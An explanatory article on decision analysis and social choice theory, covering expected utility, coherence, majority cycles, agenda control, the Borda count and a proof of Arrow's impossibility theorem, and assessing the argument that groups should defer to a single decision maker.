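# One decision maker or a group: coherent choice and Arrow's impossibility theorem

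## One decision maker: beliefs, preferences and the best choice

Decision analysis is a method for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. It starts from one person's beliefs about the uncertain facts and that person's preferences, and works out which option best serves those preferences given those beliefs. Social choice theory, a related field, studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into a single ranking or choice. Its best-known result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of seemingly modest conditions all at once. Drawing on both fields, one could argue that a group has no best choice in the sense that one person has one, and that a single decision maker is therefore preferable. The decision maker here is whoever has the authority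 to choose and whose beliefs and preferences go into the analysis. The argument depends on what "best choice" means for that person, which decision analysis defines exactly.

### Origins

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Expected utility is a probability-weighted average of numbers that represent how much the person wants each outcome. Their proof assumed gambles with known odds, such as lotteries. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed that restriction by deriving both the person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences. Frank Ramsey had proposed more or less the same result in 1926, though without a full proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

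Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford turned this into advice for managers and officials. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that he, his colleague Robert Schlaifer and their students collected probabilities from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford, when even sympathetic statisticians doubted that experts would cooperate. According to Howard's former colleagues in OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a participant in a seminar at General Electric asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste, and Howard later coined the name "decision analysis". Raiffa came up with the same name independently. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) quotes Howard's 1966 definition, "a logical procedure for the balancing of the factors that influence a decision".

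### Howard's five rules

Howard condensed the theory into five rules that a person can agree to or refuse. The consulting firm he co-founded presents them under his own title for them, in SDG's *The 5 Rules of Actional Thought*. A fuller statement comes from a blogger writing as Vaniver, in *5 Axioms of Decision Making* (2011):

1. Probability: the person gives a probability to every uncertainty that matters to the decision, and these probabilities are consistent with one another.
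2. Order: the person ranks the outcomes without cycles. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Equivalence: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which getting B for certain is exactly as good, to that person, as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. This p is the indifference probability.
4. Substitution: the person is willing to swap a certain outcome for its equivalent gamble, or the gamble for the outcome, wherever one of them appears.
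5. Choice: between two gambles that both end in either A or C, a person who prefers A takes the one with the higher probability of A.

The owner of a small firm must launch a product now or wait a year. She most wants to launch into strong demand and least wants to launch into weak demand, with waiting in between. She puts the probability of strong demand at 0.6. An analyst asks her what value of p would make her indifferent between waiting and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. She answers 0.5. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, waiting is therefore worth 0.5 to her.

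Substitution now puts both options into the same form. Launching is a 0.6 chance of the best outcome, and waiting is as good to her as a 0.5 chance of it. By the fifth rule she should launch. (The 0.5 is only a measuring device. If she waits, she has no chance at all of launching into strong demand this year; the number records how much she wants what waiting does bring.)

The same steps work for any number of outcomes. Write u(o) for the indifference probability of outcome o, measured against the best and worst outcomes in the problem. Suppose an option leads to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on up to oₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂ up to pₙ. Replace each outcome by its equivalent gamble, and the option becomes a two-stage gamble that can end only in the best outcome or the worst. The laws of probability give the total chance of the best one:

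p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The fifth rule picks the option for which this total is largest. The total is the option's expected utility, and u is the person's utility function. Savage wrote the formula with the probabilities attached to states of the world, such as strong or weak demand, so that each option f has some outcome f(s) in each state s:

U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s))

For the owner, U(launch) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and U(wait) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

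The best choice doesn't depend on using a scale from 0 to 1. If the worst outcome counts as 10 and the best as 30, waiting scores 20 and launching scores 22, so launching is still better. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Although this is harmless for one person's decisions, it causes a good deal of trouble when two people are involved.

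### Coherence, and why anyone would want it

A decision maker is coherent when her preferences are consistent with the axioms of expected utility, which means that they contain no cycles and that her choices fit one probability function and one utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern required that a person can compare any two gambles (completeness), that her preferences never form a cycle (transitivity), that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good (continuity), and that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence). Howard's rules largely match these older axioms. Order corresponds to completeness and transitivity, Equivalence corresponds to continuity, and Substitution relies on independence.

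Howard's rules require the decision maker to state her probabilities, whereas Savage inferred them from her choices. For example, the owner could be offered a choice between a prize if demand turns out strong and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 55 of the 100 balls are red. If she would rather bet on demand, she thinks the probability of strong demand is greater than 0.55. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her whichever event occurs and its size does not affect what she thinks likely. Savage made both conditions axioms. Together with his other axioms, they leave exactly one probability function that fits everything she would choose.

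The usual argument for ruling out cycles is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, he willingly trades it for B, and then B for C. Since he prefers A to C, he will then pay a small sum to get A back. He ends up with A again but less money, even though every trade was consistent with his preferences.

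The other axioms are easier to resist. Many philosophers think it is not irrational to have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. The common fallback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Jeffrey, allows a person gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without violating the other axioms. Continuity can seem absurd because it implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10, but people do cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is the most disputed axiom because many people knowingly violate it in their choices from certain pairs of lotteries and do not feel foolish afterwards.

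Manski, an economist, objects to the whole approach. He argues that a decision maker wants to choose well from the options she actually has, so he counts any decision rule as rational if it respects dominance. This means roughly that the rule never picks an option when another is sure to do at least as well and might do better, or when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of welfare. Expected utility passes this test, but so do other rules. In the owner's case neither option dominates, because launching does better than waiting if demand is strong and worse if it is weak. If she followed a cautious rule and compared only the worst possible results, she would wait, and Manski's test allows that too. If he is right, one person often has no unique best choice either, and a group without one is less unusual than the comparison with an ideal individual suggests.

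### In what sense the answer is best

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), call a theory of choice descriptive if it describes how people choose, normative if it sets out how an ideally rational agent would choose, and prescriptive if it helps actual people choose better. The axioms belong to normative theory, but decision analysis uses them prescriptively. A person who accepts the axioms and has stated her probabilities and utilities should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is her best choice, or prescriptive optimum.

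In one of their examples, Ms Jones must choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients on treatment A, 10 die during treatment, 20 more die within the first year, 32 die between the first and fifth years, and 38 live longer than that. For treatment B the figures are 0, 21, 53 and 26. The analyst asks her to imagine drawing one of 100 balls at random, each labelled with her fate under A and her fate under B. The labels can be arranged so that 78 balls show the same fate for both treatments. Those balls give her no reason to prefer either treatment, so she considers only the other 22. Under A, 10 of these show death during treatment and 12 show survival past five years. Under B, 1 shows death in the first year and 21 show death between the first and fifth years. The analyst makes A slightly worse, with 11 deaths during treatment and 11 long survivals, and B slightly better,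 with all 22 deaths between the first and fifth years. He then asks whether she would exchange certain death in that middle period for an even chance of dying at once or living past five years. She would, so she prefers the worsened A to the improved B, and by the rules she should prefer A to B.

Bell and colleagues point out that this argument leaves out regret. Ms Jones might ask whether, after picking A and drawing a ball, she would find out what B would have given her. The prospect of regretting her choice may matter to her. If it does, an analyst who ignores it has solved a simpler problem than the one she faces.

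In practice, clients build a utility function gradually. Bell and colleagues describe them answering simple hypothetical questions, noticing where their answers conflict, and revising them until they are consistent. This can be slow. David Heckerman reports in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) that it took about 60 hours to get the utilities from one expert for Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists with diagnosis. The expert's unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which he priced at $20. When Heckerman asked what he would pay to avoid risks ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, his answers agreed with a single price per unit of risk to within a factor of two. His answers were therefore fairly consistent, but much less exact than the numbers in the formula.

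It is harder to say whether people who use this method end up better off. Bell and colleagues, who favoured it, admitted that they could not cite a trial in which decision makers trained in the method did better than a control group. They mentioned some favourable laboratory data but did not expect it to convince sceptics. The case for the method rested mainly on the appeal of the axioms.

The best choice also depends on the person. Howard held that a probability expresses an individual's state of knowledge, and the formula uses that probability as given. If the owner has a more pessimistic partner who puts the probability of strong demand at 0.4, he should wait by the same calculation, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. Another partner might agree with the owner about demand but value waiting at 0.7 because he hates the thought of a failed launch. He should wait too. Each of the three has a best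 choice, and the formula does not determine which of them is right.

Coherence also does not guarantee accuracy. Someone who gives strong demand a probability of 0.99 because of a horoscope can satisfy all five rules. His best choice is to launch, and he may well lose his money. Conversely, a person whose preferences are circular in places may still know the market and choose well in it.

### Terms for groups

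Suppose that three partners, Ana, Ben and Chloe, now own the firm jointly and have a third option, selling the design to a competitor. A profile lists every member's preferences, or their beliefs and preferences together. In one profile, Ana and Ben rank launching first, waiting second and selling last, while Chloe ranks waiting first, launching second and selling last. An aggregation rule turns every admissible profile into one group ranking, belief or choice. For example, majority voting on each pair of options turns this profile into a group ranking of launching first, waiting second and selling last. The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer one option to another if every member does. All three partners prefer launching to selling, so a group ranking with selling above launching would violate the condition.

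Ordinal information gives only the order of a person's options. For example, Ana prefers launching to waiting and waiting to selling. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of the gaps, so it tells us that Ana places waiting three quarters of the way up from selling to launching. Calculating expected utility requires cardinal information. If the original owner had told the analyst only that waiting came between her best and worst outcomes, the utility of waiting could have been anything between 0 and 1. Launching beats waiting only if that utility is below 0.6, so the analyst could not have determined which was better.

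An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one member gains more than another or is better off, such as the judgement that Ana would gain more from a launch than Chloe would lose. These utility functions do not support such judgements on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank three holidays in the same order and have the same indifference probability, 3/4, for the middle one. The holidays might range from living hell to a dream come true for one person, and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their answers about gambles would still be identical, because each person's answers fix a scale with its own zero and unit, and no question about one person's gambles connects that scale to anyone else's.

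## The argument that a group has no best choice

A decision analyst can work out Ana's best choice once she has stated her probabilities and utilities. For the three partners together he would have three sets of answers, which may point to different options. Some theorists conclude that the partners as a group have no best choice, and some go further and conclude that one person should decide. In steps, the reasoning is:

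1. An option is a best choice only relative to one set of beliefs and one set of preferences.
2. The members of a group usually differ in their beliefs, their preferences or both.
3. No acceptable rule merges these into one set of beliefs and one set of preferences.
4. Therefore a group has no best choice.
5. Therefore one person should decide.

Step 1 repeats the definition of a best choice in decision analysis, and hardly anyone would deny step 2. Step 3 relies on Arrow's theorem for preferences, and on later theorems for groups whose members also differ in their beliefs. These theorems apply to rules that must work for every possible profile. *Impossible by design?*, by McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan, points out that a particular group can still arrive at a fair ranking under Arrow's theorem. The theorem only excludes a procedure that always produces one. Step 4 is therefore too strong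 if it covers every group on every occasion. If the partners have the same beliefs and the same preferences, they have a best choice in the same sense as Ana does.

### Who holds it

Some decision analysts accept the argument as far as step 4. French and Argyris (2017), in *Decision Analysis and Political Processes*, suggest that a text on the subject might open with the words "Group decisions do not exist!" They are alluding to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who began his main work by saying the same of probability. In their view a "group decision" is just the outcome of a social process, such as voting, trading favours across several decisions, or going along with a chairperson who thinks she sees agreement. They reject the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's claim that a group can have its own probabilities and utilities, because his method needs a common scale for different people's utilities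 and they see no one in the group who could supply it.

They don't go on to step 5. For groups within an organisation, they recommend a decision conference, in which a facilitator builds a trial model with the group and varies its numbers to find out where members disagree. The model is only a starting point for discussion. Such groups usually agree on what to do, partly because colleagues share many aims and partly for reasons outside the model, such as favours owed and old loyalties.

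The engineer George Hazelrigg does take the last step. From 1996 he argued that engineering design consists of decisions, and that rational design needs a single decision maker. According to Frey's lecture slides in *Axiomatic Design*, he also claims that Arrow's theorem makes irrationality "practically assured", that a customer-centred view of design is impossible, and that engineers who work without his axioms typically lose half or more of the bottom line.

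Hazelrigg and Saari give a later and more careful version in *Toward a Theory of Systems Engineering*. They start from the preference "I want the best system I can get" and ask what must be true for a best system to exist. Someone must have complete and transitive preferences over the outcomes. The set of options must also include its limits. If a product improves with weight but must weigh less than 100 pounds, no permitted weight is best, because a slightly heavier one is always permitted too.

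Hazelrigg and Saari argue that the conditions on preferences hold as long as a project has one manager who is also the design engineer. Large projects rarely have such a manager. They propose that everyone work from one stated preference and one set of probabilities, with incentives to match. Many people can then make choices, provided they all choose as the single decision maker would. A National Academies report listed Hazelrigg's theory among those that designers do not widely use, on the grounds that it applies only in narrow circumstances.

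### A majority cycle

Suppose the partners need an office and can lease building A, B or C. They rank the buildings as follows:

- Ana: A, then B, then C
- Ben: B, then C, then A
- Chloe: C, then A, then B

The three partners vote on two buildings at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no partner's own ranking does. Whichever building they lease, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and Hazelrigg used the same three rankings for a team of engineers.

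The partners are now open to a money pump. Suppose they hold the lease on A, and a broker offers to swap leases for a fee of $100 per swap, which is too little to change anyone's vote. Ben and Chloe outvote Ana and swap A for C. Ana and Ben outvote Chloe and swap C for B. Then Ana and Chloe outvote Ben and swap B for A. The firm is back in building A with $300 less. Each partner voted for two of the swaps and against one, and all three are worse off.

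The broker succeeds only because the partners vote on each offer separately. If one of them had put the whole round trip to a vote, all three would have rejected it. They could also agree never to go back to a building they have given up. This would limit the loss to $200 but leave them in B, although a majority would prefer A.

The order of the votes matters even if swaps are free. Suppose the partners vote on two buildings and then compare the winner with the third:

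| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The building that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. Political scientists call this agenda control. Ana would start with B against C, so that A enters last. According to *Beating the system* (Farrell, 2003), the political scientist William Riker concluded that there is no such thing as the will of the people, because the result of a vote depends as much on how someone presents the choices as on what voters prefer. That is a fair description of the office vote, but not of every vote. When the partners were deciding whether to launch, wait or sell, launching beat both other options, so it would win in any order.

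A voter can sometimes get around an unfavourable agenda by voting against her own preference. If A meets B first, Ana can foresee that A will win and then lose to C, which she likes least. If she votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds and she gets her second choice. McComb and colleagues note that members of a small design team may know one another's preferences well enough to vote this way.

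In the office example the partners at least never end up with a building that all of them like less than another. With more options this can happen too, as Hazelrigg (2023), in *Is It Time for a New Pedagogy for Engineering Education?*, demonstrates. A team of three, Jan, Pat and Michael, votes on three changes to a product, one after another. Of the versions that matter here, their rankings from best to worst are:

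- Jan: changes 1 and 2, change 1 only, the original, all three changes
- Pat: change 1 only, the original, all three changes, changes 1 and 2
- Michael: the original, all three changes, changes 1 and 2, change 1 only

Jan and Pat vote for change 1. Jan and Michael then vote to add change 2, and finally Pat and Michael vote to add change 3. A majority approved every step, yet all three members prefer the original to the final product, so the process has violated the Pareto condition. Under Hazelrigg's full rankings, the team would have adopted only change 1 if it had voted on the changes in the order 2, 3, 1.

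Three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of those, or about 1 in 18, produce a majority cycle. The share rises with more options, but people's rankings are rarely random. *Do design decisions depend on “dictators”?* reports simulations in which even a little shared structure in how people relate the options to one another made irrational group preferences far less likely, and somewhat more structure kept their probability below 5%. "Practically assured" is therefore an exaggeration for many small groups, but a rule that fails even occasionally cannot serve as a general definition of the group's best choice.

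### When there is no cycle

In the partners' decision about the launch, majority voting produces no cycle. They can rule out selling the design, since all three prefer launching. Launching and waiting both remain, because Ana and Ben prefer to launch and Chloe prefers to wait. Economists call such options Pareto efficient, which means that no other option is better for someone and worse for no one. Most groups have several Pareto efficient options. A majority of the partners would launch, but the axioms of expected utility give no reason to follow the majority.

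Other rules may give other answers. In another of Hazelrigg's examples, a manufacturer asks 100 children to name their favourite colour of ball. Red gets 45 votes, green 25, orange 17, yellow 13 and blue none. Yet blue is every child's second choice, so in two-way votes it beats red by 55 to 45 and each of the other colours by at least 75 to 25. Red wins the survey but loses to every other colour in a two-way vote. The children do not all agree on the order of any two colours, so a rule requiring unanimity cannot choose between them either.

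The partners could add up their utilities instead, but for that they need weights. Give each partner a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Ana puts waiting at 0.75 and Ben puts it at 0.85. Chloe, who most wants to wait, puts launching at 0.2. With equal weights the totals are:

Launching: 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2

Waiting: 0.75 + 0.85 + 1 = 2.6

So waiting wins, although a majority prefers launching. If Chloe counts less than half as much as each of the others, launching wins. Equal weights on these scales are no more neutral than other weights, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If Chloe's scale ran from 0 to 0.4 instead, the group would launch even with equal weights. To set the weights, someone has to compare Chloe's gain with Ana's and Ben's losses, and the axioms do not supply that comparison.

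### From no best choice to a single decision maker

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. If the group has no best choice, putting Ana in charge won't create one. Her choice will be best by her own beliefs and preferences, not best for the group. Recommending her as decision maker requires a further premise about what makes one way of deciding better than another. Arrow treated dictatorship as a defect that a good rule should avoid, so anyone who infers from his theorem that one person should decide has to explain why non-dictatorship is the condition to give up.

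The argument is most convincing if "better" means more coherent. Unlike a person who satisfies the axioms, a committee that votes on pairs can fall into a cycle. But having only one decision maker doesn't guarantee coherence. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, discusses an engineer who compares four designs by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. From best to worst, the designs rank a, b, c, d on weight; c, b, d, a on power-to-weight ratio; and d, a, b, c on cost. If she prefers whichever of two designs is better on most criteria, she will prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a.

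She can escape this cycle by deciding how much extra cost a lighter design is worth to her. The philosopher Maarten Franssen thinks Arrow's theorem applies to her problem as much as to a team's, while the engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson think combining criteria is a different task from combining people's preferences. One person has an advantage over a committee here, because she can consult her own preferences about cost and weight, while the partners have no shared preferences to consult about Ana's losses and Chloe's gains. But an individual has this advantage only if she has worked out her trade-offs.

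Accuracy is a separate matter, as the man who trusts his horoscope illustrates. In *Collective Wisdom*, List distinguishes between whether a group's judgements are consistent with one another and whether they correspond to the facts. A panel may be right on most questions and still contradict itself. Condorcet, who discovered the cycle, also proved a theorem that favours groups. If jurors judge independently and all have the same chance of being right, better than even but less than certain, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Whether real groups decide more accurately than real individuals is an empirical question. So is Hazelrigg's claim about the bottom line, because axioms alone cannot yield a factor of two.

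Hazelrigg and Saari prove that choices based on any preference other than the project's own can never improve the system's performance and generally lower it. But they measure performance by the project's own preference, so the result is true almost by definition. If the manager wants profit and an engineer wants low weight, the engineer's favourite design cannot earn more than the most profitable one, just as the manager's favourite cannot be lighter than the lightest one. The theorem also assumes that the outcome of each design is known. If the manager misjudges demand, the design she expects to earn most may earn less than the one her engineers would have chosen.

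Hazelrigg's critics in engineering have often appealed to practical results like these. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) defend a method that compares designs in pairs and violates one of Arrow's conditions. They call the theoretical consequences devastating but doubt that the practical consequences are.

If "better" means fairer, a single decision maker can do badly. Hazelrigg describes three customers, John, Pam and Hank, and a product with three features, each of which comes in version A or B. John refuses to buy the product if feature 1 is in version A, Pam refuses if feature 2 is, and Hank refuses if feature 3 is. For the other two features, each customer prefers version A but would accept B. A majority vote on each feature gives a product with version A throughout, which nobody would buy. Hazelrigg uses this example to criticize the Pugh method, a popular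 design procedure, but it also applies to one-person rule. If John designs the product to suit himself, he chooses B for the first feature and A for the other two, and neither Pam nor Hank will buy it. All three would accept a product with version B throughout. A manufacturer who wants to sell as many as possible would choose that product, but only because her own preference takes account of what all three customers want.

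One person can often decide faster than a group. List mentions the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers as bodies that require so much agreement that they frequently have to suspend judgement. However, the difficulty of reaching agreement would remain even if every group had a best choice. A thorough analysis for one person can also be slow. Heckerman, for example, spent 60 hours with a single expert.

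### Which person should decide

The argument does not show who should decide. In the office example, Ana would choose A, Ben would choose B and Chloe would choose C. Suppose they vote on which of them should decide, and each judges a candidate by the building that candidate would pick. Ana beats Ben, Ben beats Chloe and Chloe beats Ana, so the vote produces the same cycle as before.

In practice, ownership, law or an organisation's rules usually settle who decides before any analysis begins. French and Argyris describe organisations in which the chairperson has all the authority and the other members mostly advise. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* similarly proposes that the analyst work with one accountable decision maker and a group of key players to build a model that represents everyone's concerns. Hazelrigg and Saari let the project manager or systems engineer define what "best"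 means. Hazelrigg also accepts that two people with the same information can reasonably choose differently. Putting Ana in charge therefore means leasing building A, and the reasons for choosing her over Ben or Chloe must come from outside the axioms.

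## Arrow's theorem: the conditions and the proof

Majority voting left the partners with a cycle of buildings, but some other rule might have given them a ranking. Condorcet and many after him studied the faults of one voting procedure at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, started instead with properties that a good procedure should have. He asked which procedures have these properties and found that none has them all.

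### The statement

The theorem applies to a fixed set of at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Each person ranks the options, possibly with ties. No aggregation rule can meet all five of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
2. Group ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
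3. Pareto condition: if every member strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every member ranks x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the group also ranks x and y the same way in both.
5. No dictator: there is no member whose every strict preference is also the group's in every profile.

With only two options, majority voting meets all five. A group of one has a dictator by definition.

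Arrow's original version of the theorem, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), used two other requirements in place of the Pareto condition. An option must never lose ground because members come to like it more, and the rule must never fix the order of two options regardless of what members want. Together with independence, these requirements imply the Pareto condition. Arrow called his conditions value judgements that anyone could question, so each of them needs a defence.

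### Reasons for the conditions

The partners want to settle on a rule before they know what they will disagree about. Three people who rank three buildings, with ties allowed, can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, and a rule that did not work for some of them might fail when the partners needed it. Arrow defended unrestricted domain on the grounds that we do not know people's preferences in advance. If we do know something about them, the condition is stronger than necessary. When selfish people divide a pie, for example, the rule need not handle someone who wants a smaller slice. But weakening the condition a little does not avoid the impossibility, because a typical proof needs only three options that members might rank in any order.

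Arrow first required the group ranking to be transitive because he wanted groups to choose rationally in the same sense as a person. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this transfers a property of individual choice to collective choice. Arrow defended the condition differently in the second edition of his book, arguing that a group with a transitive ranking makes the same choice whatever order it compares the options in. In the office vote, by contrast, the building that entered last always won. Agenda control is a problem whether or not a group resembles a person, so Buchanan's objection is not enough to reject the condition.

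Arrow thought that no one could dispute the Pareto condition without "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want." If the condition were dropped, the partners could adopt a rule that always ranks the buildings alphabetically, which meets the other four conditions but ignores the partners' preferences.

Independence is harder to defend. Arrow argued that if a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings, the officials should cross out that candidate's name and choose among the others as if that person had never stood. He then described a club that gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. Two members rank the candidates X, Y, Z, W and a third ranks them Z, W, X, Y. X wins with 10 points to Z's 8. Without Y, whom all three members rank below X, the club gives 3, 2 and 1 points, and X and Z tie at 7.

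The example of a candidate's death is persuasive, but it doesn't quite fit the independence condition, which concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of options. When a candidate dies, the options change but everyone's preferences stay the same. Whether Arrow confused the two cases is still disputed.

He later added that we can observe people's preferences only among the options they have. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied with an example from the 2000 American presidential election. Independence implies that the group's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it also implies that the ranking should not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and preferences about him were as observable as any others.

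Arrow also believed that comparing the strength of different people's preferences has no meaning, and independence helps to keep such comparisons out of the group's ranking. Suppose Ana ranks building A just above building B, while Chloe ranks B first and A last, with a dozen other buildings in between. Those dozen buildings might suggest that Chloe cares more than Ana about the choice between A and B. Independence excludes this evidence, because the group's ranking of A and B can't depend on where anyone ranks the other buildings. Anyone who thinks the evidence is worth something has a reason to reject the condition.

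### How the Borda count breaks independence

Arrow's club was using a form of the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and 0 to her third, and the totals give the group's ranking. Suppose that five people vote on A, B and C. Three of them rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. The two then move C to the bottom of their lists, so that they rank B over A over C:

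| Rankings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters A, B, C; two voters B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Three voters A, B, C; two voters B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |

B leads A by 7 to 6 in the first profile, and A leads B by 8 to 7 in the second. In both, the same three voters prefer A to B and the other two prefer B to A. The group's ranking of A and B therefore depends on where two of the voters rank C, even though C has no chance of winning.

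A supporter of the Borda count might reply that the change is relevant. The two voters at first rank A behind even C, which suggests that they dislike it, and later rank it second. The points reflect this difference, but using them requires assuming that the step from first to second place is worth the same as the step from second to third, and the same for every voter. We can't tell from rankings alone whether that is true.

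### What counts as a dictator

Arrow calls a member a dictator if, whenever that member strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too. The definition requires only this agreement, not the power that the word ordinarily implies. When the dictator is indifferent between two options, the other members may decide how the group ranks them.

The encyclopedia's entry on the theorem shows how odd this can be with the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and copies whoever sits nearest to him. He joins a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Because he always agrees with his neighbour, he is always in the majority, so he meets the definition of a dictator even though he only follows. Unrestricted domain excludes this case. It allows every profile, including some in which the dictator disagrees with everyone else and the group's ranking still matches hers.

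A dictator in this sense need not be selfish. The rankings in Arrow's theorem express people's values as well as their tastes, including their views about fairness. If Ana ranks the buildings after considering how each would suit Ben and Chloe, and the firm always adopts her ranking, she is still a dictator. But a manager with full legal authority is not a dictator if she sets her own ranking aside whenever most of her staff disagree with it.

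### The proof

Take any rule that meets the first four conditions. The proof shows that it must have a dictator.

A set of members is decisive for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does, no matter how the other members rank the two. By the Pareto condition, the whole group is decisive for every pair. A dictator is one person who is decisive for every pair. The proof starts with the whole group and removes people until only one is left.

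The proof also needs a weaker idea. A set prevails on x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set prefers x and everyone outside it prefers y. A single profile is enough to establish this, because independence guarantees that the group ranks x and y the same way in every profile where each person's preference between them is the same.

**From one pair to every pair.** Suppose that Ana prevails on A over B. Consider these rankings:

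- Ana: A, then B, then C
- Ben and Chloe: B first, then A and C in any order

The group ranks A above B because Ana prevails on that pair. It ranks B above C because all three partners do. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. But Ben and Chloe could have ranked A and C either way, and by independence the position of B doesn't affect how the group ranks A and C. So whenever Ana prefers A to C, the group does too, which means she is decisive for A over C.

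Now change the rankings:

- Ana: C, then A, then B
- Ben and Chloe: A last, with B and C above it in any order

All three prefer C to A, so the group ranks C above A. It ranks A above B because Ana's preference decides that pair. It therefore ranks C above B, whatever Ben and Chloe think about that pair, so Ana is decisive for C over B.

So if Ana prevails on one pair, we can replace either the option she favours or the one she opposes with a third option, and she is decisive for the new pair. Repeating this takes us from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, B over A, C over A, C over B and back to A over B, which covers every pair of the three options. Arrow's original proof for two people goes through the pairs in the same order. With more than three options, the same replacements reach the remaining pairs. The same argument works for any set of members who share a ranking.

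**From a larger set to a smaller one.** Suppose that Ana and Ben together are decisive for every pair. Give the three partners their rankings from the office vote:

- Ana: A, then B, then C
- Ben: B, then C, then A
- Chloe: C, then A, then B

Ana and Ben both prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. The group's ranking is complete, so it must also rank A relative to C, which leaves two possibilities.

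If the group ranks A above C, it agrees with Ana against both of the others, so by the previous step she is decisive for every pair.

If the group ranks C at least as high as A, then it also ranks B above A, because it ranks B above C. Ana and Chloe both prefer A to B, so in this case Ben prevails alone, and he is decisive for every pair.

Either way, Ana or Ben alone was enough. To apply this to a larger decisive set, we divide it into two parts and give one part Ana's ranking, the other Ben's, and everyone outside the set Chloe's. One of the parts must be decisive. The argument also works if nobody is outside the set, so it can begin with the whole group. Each division leaves a smaller decisive set, and since the group is finite, we eventually reach a set with one member. That member is a dictator, which contradicts the fifth condition.

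A rule cannot avoid all this by declaring a tie whenever people disagree. Suppose that Ana and Ben are the firm's only owners and use such a rule. Ana ranks the buildings A, B, C, and Ben ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so A comes above B. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, and A must then come above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so the rule declares a tie between them, and A cannot be both above C and tied with it. Arrow completed his two-person proof with this contradiction.

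A recent proof by Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, covers rankings without ties and does not shrink decisive sets. A profile is "dictatorial" for a rule if the group's ranking matches some member's and no member with a different ranking can change the group's ranking alone. Bonifacio first shows that a rule has a dictator exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial. If some profile is not dictatorial, we can use independence to rearrange the members' rankings, while keeping the group's fixed, until all the members agree on a pair that the group ranks the opposite way, which violates the Pareto condition.

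Both arguments require the group to be finite, as every firm and committee is. In an infinite group, we could keep dividing decisive sets forever without reaching a single person, and as Bonifacio notes, there need not be an individual dictator.

### What the theorem adds to the majority cycle

Arrow also began with the majority cycle, and he thought he had seen one in Congress, where the options were no federal aid to education, aid for public schools only, and aid for both public and parochial schools. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of a transitive ranking. The theorem shows that no other way of counting votes on each pair can meet all of them either.

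Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove directly that a rule produces a cycle in at least one profile if it compares every pair of options in every profile, meets the Pareto condition and independence, and has no dictator. A cycle here is a chain of preferences that returns to its starting point and has at least one strict link, even if the others are ties. Giving some members extra votes or requiring a larger majority therefore cannot remove every cycle.

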